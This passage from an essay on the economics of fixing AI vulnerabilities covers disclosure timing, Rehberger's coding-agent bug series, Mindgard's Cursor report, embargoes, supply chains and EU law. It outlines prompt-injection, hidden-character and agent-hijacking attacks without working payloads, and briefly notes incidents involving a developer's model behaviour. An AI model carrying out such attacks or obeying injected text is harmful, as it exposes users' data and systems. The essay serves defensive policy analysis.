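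Publicity can also cost a vendor money. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) found that a vendor's share price fell by about 0.6 percent on average when somebody announced a flaw in its products, and by more if no patch was available. This gives a listed company a reason to have a patch ready when the flaw is announced. Many AI start-ups are not publicly traded, but they could still lose customers and investors.

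### Patching times before and after publication

The main evidence that publication speeds up repairs comes from conventional software. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records of flaws from 2001 to 2003, drawn from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerability reports. Some vendors had heard about a flaw privately, while others learned of it when the public did.

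A flaw can start out secret and become public before the vendor patches it, so comparing average patch times for secret and public flaws would be misleading. The researchers instead estimated the chance that a vendor would patch an unpatched flaw at any given moment, which rose nearly two and a half times after publication. The 2006 conference version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, put the increase at 137 percent and estimated that immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

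If a vendor has a 1 percent chance of releasing a patch on any given day, the average wait is 100 days. If publication raises that daily chance by 137 percent, the average wait falls to about 42 days.

Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled. They suggest that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and that vendors found its analysis useful. This matters for the 2021 comparison because CERT/CC apparently helped only with the reports to toolmakers.

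The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, plotted the same data and found that publicly disclosed flaws stayed open longer. Its author suggests that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. But when he fitted a statistical model that accounted for severity, year, vendor size and whether the software was open source, he concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took 35 percent longer, or 63 percent in a revised version.

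The author seems to have read the result backwards. He used a Cox proportional hazards model, in which a positive coefficient normally means that the event, here the patch, happens sooner. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source vendors are also positive, and Arora and colleagues found faster patching in both cases. On the usual reading, private reports therefore led to patches at a 35 percent higher rate. The author calls his averaging "hand waving" and admits that the model fits poorly, so the result isn't strong evidence against Arora and colleagues, but it doesn't support them either.

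The disagreement may come from coordinated disclosure. If a finder waits for the patch before publishing, the patch counts as evidence for secrecy, even if the vendor hurried because it knew publication was coming. Estimates therefore depend a lot on how researchers treat such cases. Publication plausibly speeds up patches, but the size of the effect is less certain than the figure of two and a half times suggests. Arora and colleagues also measured whether a flaw was public, so their work is of little help in estimating the added effect of newspaper coverage.

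### Coverage of the two 2021 papers

To publicise Trojan Source, Boucher and Anderson sent a draft of the paper to two security blogs and a technology news site two days before the embargo ended. Krebs on Security covered it first, then Schneier on Security, and then The Register, Gizmodo, ZDNet, Computer Weekly, Bleeping Computer, LWN and others. According to Boucher, the researchers' website had 42,453 views in the first 48 hours and 106,697 in just under four months. Twitter was the largest source of visitors, followed by the research group's own blog.

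This coverage can't have caused the patches that toolmakers released on the day of publication, such as Rust's. They had been working towards an agreed date, though they may also have expected bad press if they missed it. Publicity could have contributed more to later responses, such as the changes to GCC and Julia and the Unicode Consortium's announcement of a working group on the problem.

Boucher also got the CVE identifiers before the press coverage. He found it slightly surprising that vendors paid more attention once he added the numbers to his emails, since anyone can get one by sending MITRE a properly formatted message. MITRE didn't appear to judge whether the flaw was a vulnerability. Perhaps the numbers helped because security teams had procedures for handling CVEs but not emails from Cambridge researchers. But Boucher doesn't say how many replies he got, and he obtained the identifiers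 only two weeks before publication, when vendors already had good reason to pay attention.

There are no comparable figures for *Bad Characters*. Boucher says only that Trojan Source got "much greater coverage", and Light Blue Touchpaper mentions a "relative lack of press interest" in attacks on machine learning. Boucher doesn't mention sending drafts of *Bad Characters* to journalists, so part of the difference may be in how hard the researchers sought coverage.

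The direction of influence is also unclear. Editors may have thought a mistranslated sentence less newsworthy than a hidden command in source code, and suppliers may have thought it less urgent for the same reason. If so, more articles might not have changed much.

Seeking publicity can also hurt academic researchers. The first conference to consider the Trojan Source paper rejected it, partly because the coverage had revealed who wrote it, which reviewers weren't supposed to know. The conference's chairs had given written permission for the release, however. Another conference later accepted the paper. Language-processing researchers already gain little by reporting flaws, and the risk of rejection gives them another reason not to publicize what they find.

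### Wide coverage without a fix

By 2025, AI flaws no longer lacked press attention. Several technology sites reported Google's refusal to fix the hidden-text flaw in Gemini, along with its reasons and FireTail's criticism. Google still announced no fix at the time, so a lack of coverage can't explain why that flaw stayed open.

A larger test came in August 2025, when Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, published a series of posts on flaws in AI agents, mostly coding agents. He had reported the flaws to the vendors first. One aim of the project, according to its website, *The Month of AI Bugs* (Embrace The Red, 2025), was to expose unresponsive vendors "to encourage accountability and timely action".

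Rehberger writes in *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) that many vendors fixed their flaws quickly, some within days, while others ignored his reports for months and a few stopped replying. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. According to their titles, two posts cover flaws in the coding agent Amp that its makers had fixed. Posts on Claude Code and GitHub Copilot carry CVE identifiers, which don't by themselves show that a fix existed.

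Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was among the silent vendors. According to *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, Rehberger reported the flaws on 6 April 2025. Cognition acknowledged the report a few days later but didn't answer his questions about a fix. He began publishing the flaws on 6 August, 122 days after reporting them.

The company behind Windsurf, another coding tool, responded in much the same way. Rehberger reported several flaws on 30 May and got an acknowledgement but no further reply. He published after about three months, as he explains in *Hijacking Windsurf*, but left out the text of his attacks because they still worked. He also mentions that Windsurf had recently lost its chief executive and other core staff, which may explain the silence better than any view about security. Devin and Windsurf account for seven of the 29 posts.

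Rehberger wrote to Amazon about its coding assistant on 5 July, and staff eventually sent him to the company's reporting programme on HackerOne. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, the programme did not cover Amazon's AI products, and adding them delayed his report by a few more days.

In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) reviewed the first half of the series and thought that fixing most of the remaining flaws would make the tools much less useful. A coding agent that has to ask before visiting any website is safer but more annoying. Publicity puts more pressure on the vendor to fix such a flaw, but the fix still means losing a feature its customers like.

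Even so, some vendors fixed flaws that others left open. Amp's makers had stopped attacks that used invisible text, while Google's coding agent Jules, which runs on Gemini, was still vulnerable to them.

Rehberger's series can't show how much the prospect of publication mattered, because no group of vendors received the same reports without it. Vendors that fixed the flaws within days probably didn't need a deadline, and a deadline plainly wasn't enough for Cognition or Windsurf.

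Publication didn't produce a quick change at Windsurf either. The security firm HiddenLayer reported a flaw to Windsurf on 1 August. According to its *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), HiddenLayer had received no response by 18 September, and it published on 17 October, 77 days after its report. Tenable (2025) did discuss a possible fix with Windsurf in early September. It suggested requiring the user's approval before the agent opens a web page, as Rehberger had recommended in August. In October, Tenable twice reminded Windsurf that it would publish on the 13th and asked for news.

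### Seven months at Cursor

One case from 2026 fits the deadline explanation better. The security company Mindgard found that Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, would run a file called git.exe if it found one in a project folder on Windows. An attacker could put malware in a file with that name, and a developer only had to open the project. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* gives the timeline:

| Date | Event |
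|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Mindgard emails Cursor's security address |
| 13 January 2026 | With no reply, Mindgard asks on LinkedIn for a contact |
| 15 January | Cursor's security chief replies and blames a failed automation |
| 16 January | HackerOne closes the report as out of scope, then reopens it after reproducing the flaw |
| February to April | Cursor doesn't answer requests for news |
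| 1 June | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish |
| 14 July | Mindgard publishes |

A public post got an answer within two days, after private emails had gone unanswered for a month. Cursor later told the press that it had "addressed" the flaw on 13 July, the day before Mindgard published. The date may be a coincidence, but after seven months it seems more likely that the coming publication led Cursor to give the repair higher priority.

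Press coverage and customers' questions followed. A customer who posted a *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* on Cursor's forum pointed out that most security reviews won't accept a news article as proof of a fix. Cursor replied that its program no longer searched the opened folder for Git on Windows. The flaw also received a CVE identifier, and the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), is dated 17 July. The repair seems to have come before the press coverage, and most of the public information about it came afterwards.

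Cursor handled other reports faster without publicity. The Hacker News (2026) notes that in February, while Mindgard was waiting, Cursor published an advisory for another Git-related flaw that it had already fixed with the finder's cooperation. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a third flaw, which Cursor fixed in three days before closing the report as "informative". Mindgard's report may have got lost, and publicity can get a lost report noticed.

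A publication date doesn't guarantee a patch. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported in September on eight flaws in seven coding agents, four of them unpatched at publication.

The Git flaws were all in ordinary code, so they show how AI companies respond to pressure, but not whether pressure can speed up retraining. The attack that made ChatGPT output memorised text tests that more directly. OpenAI mitigated the attack within the 90 days before publication, but apparently without removing the text from the model.

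### Whether embargoes can last

A deadline gives a vendor time to prepare only if nobody else publishes first. In May 2026 the security blogger Jericho argued in *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* that early publication is becoming more likely. His main example is Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw that Hyunwoo Kim reported privately to the kernel's security team. A repair then appeared in the project's public code, and another researcher recognised it as a security fix and worked out how to exploit the flaw. He published a working attack on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end.

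Jericho also expects more people to find the same flaw independently. This happened before AI tools existed, as when at least six researchers separately found one Windows flaw in 2009, but people who give similar tools the same code will probably find many of the same problems. He cites a test in which all eight small, cheap models found a flaw that Anthropic's Mythos model had found, though the testers had first picked out the relevant code for them, which made the task much easier.

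His examples are mostly embargoes that failed, so they can't show how often embargoes fail. The Trojan Source embargo apparently held for 99 days, even though it eventually covered 19 recipients. Outsiders also have more trouble working out the flaw from some machine-learning repairs than from a Linux patch, because they can't read the new code when a company changes a model or filter on its own servers. They can still prompt the product, however, and two people may well find the same trick independently.

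Shorter embargoes would suit some repairs better than others. An engineer could have a filter for tag characters ready within two weeks, but a retrained model would be hard to test and release in that time. A vendor that expects the details to leak by then has a good reason to ship the filter and put off retraining until its next model.

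## Market maturity, liability and who can apply the fix

Boucher's last explanation is that machine-learning technology and its market are less mature than those of ordinary software. He doesn't say what a mature market would do differently, but his co-author Anderson had been writing about the economics of security for two decades. On Anderson's account, a vendor keeps people ready to fix flaws if it would lose money by not doing so. In a young market it often loses little, because customers bear the damage, can't tell which product is safer, and tend to buy from the first vendor to enter the market.

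### Why leaving a flaw open can pay

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) begins with disputed cash-machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet. American banks spent less on security than European ones but suffered much less fraud. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) explains that British bank staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously, and this led to more fraud. The countries differed in other ways too, but technology and budgets do not easily explain the pattern.

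The same thing can happen with a reported flaw. Suppose an email assistant leaks messages, and a repair would cost its vendor $200,000. If the vendor does nothing, its customers will lose $1 million in total, and the vendor will lose $50,000 in sales. The vendor saves $150,000 by leaving the flaw open. If the law made it pay even a fifth of its customers' losses, the repair would be cheaper.

Customers could punish the vendor by buying a safer product only if they knew which one was safer. Anderson borrows an example from the economist George Akerlof. Half the used cars in a market are worth $3,000 and half are worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Anderson and Moore add that even software vendors often don't know how secure their products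 are.

A company choosing between two comment filters can easily compare their prices and accuracy on ordinary comments. To compare their resistance to attack, it would have to hire testers, and the next update could make their results outdated. Research has a similar bias. Musser and colleagues wrote in 2023 that academics and companies were rewarded mainly for small gains on summary scores, and that by some counts less than 1 percent of academic AI research dealt with attacks on models.

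Certificates are the usual answer to this problem, but it matters who pays for them. Under its early "Orange Book" scheme, the American government evaluated products itself and relied on the results. Under later schemes the vendor paid a commercial laboratory, so it could shop around for the most lenient one. Anderson worked on about half a dozen disputed cases under the later rules and found the evaluation unsatisfactory in all of them, though disputed cases are bound to look bad. An AI company that picks its own outside testers faces the same temptation to choose lenient ones.

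Early markets also reward speed. A product that many people use attracts more software and more users, and customers who have built their work around it find it expensive to leave. Anderson therefore thought it perfectly rational for a vendor to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A company that wants to become the standard platform also has to please outside developers, and security checks make the developers' work harder. According to Anderson and Moore, such vendors commonly ignore security at first and add it once they have captured the market. They sometimes add more than customers need, because it helps lock those customers in.

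### How ordinary software acquired its routine

Microsoft's history fits this account quite well. Windows 95 and its successor came with little security support, and in 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's web-server software. On 15 January 2002, Bill Gates sent employees a memo, "Trustworthy Computing", telling them to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. Microsoft then stopped work on Windows for about two months while its developers took security training and searched old code for flaws.

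Patches still came out whenever they were ready. Customers had to test each one before installing it on thousands of machines, and many fell behind. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. That October, Microsoft began releasing most security patches on the second Tuesday of each month, so administrators could plan for them.

When the memo was written, Windows 95 was more than six years old and Microsoft dominated its market. Chatbots became a mass-market product at the end of 2022, so on the same timetable their makers would reach the same point in 2029. One company's history is a poor guide to another's, but a lag of several years wouldn't be unusual.

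Microsoft already knew how to fix code that mishandled overlong inputs, and its monthly patch cycle got those fixes onto customers' machines. A language-model vendor could adopt the same schedule, but it would still have nothing to release for a flaw it can't remove.

Anderson's paper also includes a calculation that shows why repairing flaws one at a time achieves so little. Imagine a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, but the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only about 1 percent. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which would take 100 million hours.)

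Anderson mentions ways out of this trap. One is a single repair that removes a whole class of bugs, such as a new compiler that prevents one common kind of memory error. Another is to keep the part of the system that security depends on small enough to check. In machine learning, an input filter is a similar repair for hidden characters, because one filter can stop thousands of variants. Prompt injection has no comparable repair, though limiting what an assistant may do is a version of the second approach.

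### From the developer to the user

A model often passes through several organisations, and the one that suffers from a flaw may be unable to repair it. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) mentions a retailer that uses a vision model to process returned goods and loses money when fraudsters exploit the model's weaknesses. The retailer controls how it uses the model but had no part in training it.

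Suppose a developer trained a model, and a software company fine-tuned it on pictures of returned goods and sold it to a retailer. A fraudster finds that a sticker on an empty phone box makes the model accept the box as a phone.

| Party | Retrain | Filter or restrict | Switch version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, from the beginning if necessary | Yes, on its own servers | Yes, for everyone who uses its servers |
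| Software company (fine-tuner) | Only by training the developer's model further | Yes, in the product it sells | Yes, but it must fine-tune the new version again |
| Retailer (deployer) | Usually not | Yes, in its own procedures | Only if a supplier offers another version |
| Shop assistant (user) | No | No | No |

The retailer has the strongest reason to act, since it pays the refunds. It can make staff open every box worth more than $200, which would stop the fraud but take up some of the time the model was supposed to save. The software company can add pictures of stickers to its training data. The developer could make the original model harder to fool, but it has thousands of other customers and is probably not interested in fixing a problem with phone boxes. The shop assistant can report the problem but has to wait for someone else to fix it.

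If the developer does release a better model, the retailer's copy stays the same until the software company fine-tunes the new model, tests it and delivers it. Musser and colleagues warn that a mitigation may not work equally well on every fine-tuned version, so each company along the chain has to check for itself. They also found that companies rarely told customers or others in the supply chain what they knew about flaws in AI systems, so a company may not know that it needs to check.

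A developer loses even more control if it publishes the model's weights. It can take down the file, release a corrected model and urge people to switch, but it can't delete the copies already downloaded or the fine-tuned models that others have made from them and published under new names. Old versions of open-source programs also stay in circulation, but scanners can identify vulnerable ones by checking their version numbers against a list of known flaws. Musser and colleagues found no standard way to track models and their vulnerabilities, which made it hard to know how many vulnerable systems were running.

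One advantage of published weights for repairs is that a hospital running its own copy can fine-tune it without asking the developer, even if the developer has gone out of business, though few hospitals have the staff to do this.

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can change the model for every customer at once, as Microsoft did with its repair of EchoLeak, but the change may break products that rely on the old behaviour. An insurer might spend months testing its claims software with one version, then find that the new one writes dates differently. Many customers therefore stay pinned to an old version that still has the flaw. An input filter placed in front of all the versions protects these customers too, which is another reason for a vendor to prefer filtering to retraining.

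### What European law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the most direct attempt to change these incentives. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a network or another device. It takes effect in stages, and the first large one began on 11 September 2026, when manufacturers had to start reporting flaws that attackers are exploiting.

*Frequently Asked Questions*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the reporting deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a patch or mitigation becomes available. The rules also cover products already on the market, but a manufacturer that knew about the attacks before 11 September doesn't have to report them retrospectively.

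The duty applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious attacker has used the flaw on somebody's system without permission, so a researcher's demonstration isn't enough. Microsoft knew of no customers affected by EchoLeak, so a similar case today would probably not have to be reported. The deadline for the final report depends on a fix being available, so a vendor that never produces a fix doesn't have to submit that report.

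The duties that directly concern repairs begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to handle vulnerabilities effectively throughout a stated support period. The European Union's *Annexes to the Cyber Resilience Act* also require products to be "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" when manufacturers put them on the market. Taken literally, this could be a problem for anyone selling an assistant that reads email, since prompt injection is a known flaw without a complete fix. But the Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively under practical conditions, so a vendor could argue that its assistant complies because the application stops it from sending anything to strangers. That would give vendors a legal reason to limit the assistant's permissions, but little reason to retrain the model.

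Whether the Act applies to the model depends on how the customer gets it. A manufacturer's own remote service counts as part of a product if the product needs it to work, and the Act gives the example of a mobile app that relies on its maker's servers. Websites that don't support such a product are outside the Act. A chatbot available only in a web browser would therefore probably be outside it, while the same chatbot in a phone app would be covered, together with the servers the app needs. If a start-up sells an app that calls another company's model, the start-up is responsible for the app, but the model seems to fall outside the Act because it is a cloud service developed outside the start-up's responsibility. A separate EU directive requires larger cloud companies to manage their security risks.

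The Act's definitions also leave it unclear whether model weights are covered. The Act defines software as the part of a system "which consists of computer code", and a file of weights is arguably data. But it defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit, which fits prompt injection fairly well. A model inside a finished app is therefore probably covered as part of the app, but a file of weights on its own is harder to classify. If the developer gives the file away under a true open-source licence and makes no money from it, the Act mostly doesn't apply.

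The EU's AI Act deals with model behaviour more explicitly. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets credit, it requires protection against tampering with training data and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most such uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate. Even then, they wouldn't apply to most translation services and comment filters, the kinds of product in which Boucher and Anderson found hidden-character flaws, because these are not normally high-risk.

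Since August 2025, the AI Act has applied separate rules to the most powerful general-purpose models. Chee (2025) reports in *AI Models With Systemic Risks Given Pointers on Complying With EU Rules* that developers of these models must assess and reduce risks, test the models with simulated attacks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and misuse. The rules concern large risks, such as those to public health or safety, and would probably not cover an assistant that names the wrong organiser for a meeting.

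Unlike those two laws, the EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people harmed by a flaw claim compensation, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and injured people don't have to prove that the maker was negligent. A maker can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. It loses that defence if the product is defective because it lacks a software update needed for safety that the maker could have supplied.

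The directive comes closest to making vendors pay for unpatched flaws, but only for some kinds of harm. People can claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to their property, and for the loss or corruption of private data. They can't claim merely because an assistant leaked their messages, and companies can't claim at all. Most of the flaws that researchers have reported in language models so far cause leaks or wrong answers, so they would rarely lead to a claim.

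| Law | Main duty | In force | Reaches a model's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Report flaws under attack | September 2026 | If the model is part of a covered product |
| Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | Handle vulnerabilities during the support period | December 2027 | As above |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Resist manipulated inputs and training data | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, by name |
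| AI Act, most powerful models | Test for and reduce large-scale risks | August 2025 | Yes, for severe risks |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensate people for harm | December 2026 | Yes, if it injures someone or damages property or private data |

American vendors face less pressure at home. Musser and colleagues found that courts almost never ruled on who was liable for poor security, because most claims failed earlier for other reasons, such as contracts that disclaimed responsibility. The Federal Trade Commission had acted against many companies that failed to protect customers' data. It might also treat a vendor's exaggerated claims about a model's robustness as deceptive, but in 2023 this was an informed guess that no case had tested.

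Regulators can also help before anyone gets hurt. *Snitches Get Stitches*, a 2020 paper on whistleblowing, describes how a group of security researchers stopped reporting flaws in payment systems to the banks, which sometimes threatened to sue, and went to the banking regulators instead. According to the paper, the regulators pushed the whole industry to fix the problem and, with luck, added a test to make sure it stayed fixed. ENISA plans to let anyone report vulnerabilities voluntarily through its new platform later. Researchers whose reports a vendor has closed as "not a bug" would then have somewhere else to send them, at least for products that the Cyber Resilience Act covers.

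### What companies disclose and where they put their staff

Large companies say little in public about the security of their AI systems. Saeri and colleagues examined 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including an annual report from each, and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. Of the 100 largest companies, 15 mentioned vulnerabilities in AI systems, while 35 mentioned weapons and cyberattacks, a category that covers other people's use of AI to cause harm.

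An estimated 2.4 percent of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledged AI security vulnerabilities, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.4 percent. The study's weighting implies that only one of the 100 companies sampled from outside the top 100 did so.

Companies may do more or less about a risk than their reports suggest. Seventy-one of the 100 largest companies described some measure against AI risks, but rarely in enough detail for the researchers to tell which risk it addressed. The sample also leaves out several leading AI developers, whose shares aren't publicly traded. Still, investors and customers would learn almost nothing from these reports about how the companies compare in handling AI flaws. In Akerlof's model of the used-car market, good cars disappear under the same condition, when buyers can't tell them from bad ones.

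Requiring companies to publish how many unpatched vulnerabilities they have might help. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British companies that cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8 percent, relative to similar European companies, after they were required to publish them. But vulnerabilities are harder to count than emissions, and a company could lower its published number by rejecting more vulnerability reports.

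Some developers have begun to move staff into security work. In August 2026, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy after incidents in its own tests. Like Microsoft's pause in 2002, the move followed problems and delayed new features in a competitive market. But the incidents concerned the behavior of the company's models, and much reliability and privacy work doesn't involve fixing vulnerabilities. It is too early to tell whether vulnerabilities reported by outsiders will be fixed any sooner.

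### Whether maturity would be enough

If the maturity explanation is right, the gap should close as the market settles, and some evidence supports this. Cobalt's customers fix a larger share of serious findings in language-model applications than a year earlier, and many vendors now pay for reports they used to exclude. Buyers are also learning what to ask for. Cursor's customers, for example, demanded a proper advisory.

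But age alone doesn't seem to produce good security. British banks had run cash machines for years before fraud forced them to take complaints seriously. Commercial software was decades old in 2006, when Anderson and Moore wrote that most of it contained flaws that vendors could easily have prevented, and that vendors had passed most of the risk to their customers. More recently, Google declined to fix Gemini's handling of hidden text. The market for AI assistants was young, but Google already had a long-established security team and one of the best-known bounty programmes in the industry.

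The theory also assumes that one vendor eventually wins the market and can then afford to spend on security. This may not happen with language models. A company that rents a model can often switch to a rival's after a few weeks of testing, which is much easier than replacing Windows was. If no vendor feels safe from competitors, the pressure to ship first could last indefinitely. Easy switching could also push vendors to improve security, because customers can leave a vendor that ignores it, but at present customers mostly can't tell which vendors are more secure.

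Mature markets usually also have insurance. An insurer that charged more for badly defended systems would give companies a reason to fix them, and its claims records would show which defences work. Anderson and Moore explain that insurance for ordinary software has been slow to develop because one flaw can hit thousands of companies running the same program at once, and few insurers want that risk. Many AI products depend on the same few models, so the problem is likely to be at least as bad for them.

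New kinds of product also keep restarting the process. Chatbot makers had barely agreed on how to handle hidden characters when coding agents arrived, and several of those shipped with the same flaw. A team that builds an agent in a hurry gets the model's weaknesses without necessarily getting the filters and practices that an older team put around the same model. Google's search engine handled some invisible characters well, but its newer chatbot did not.
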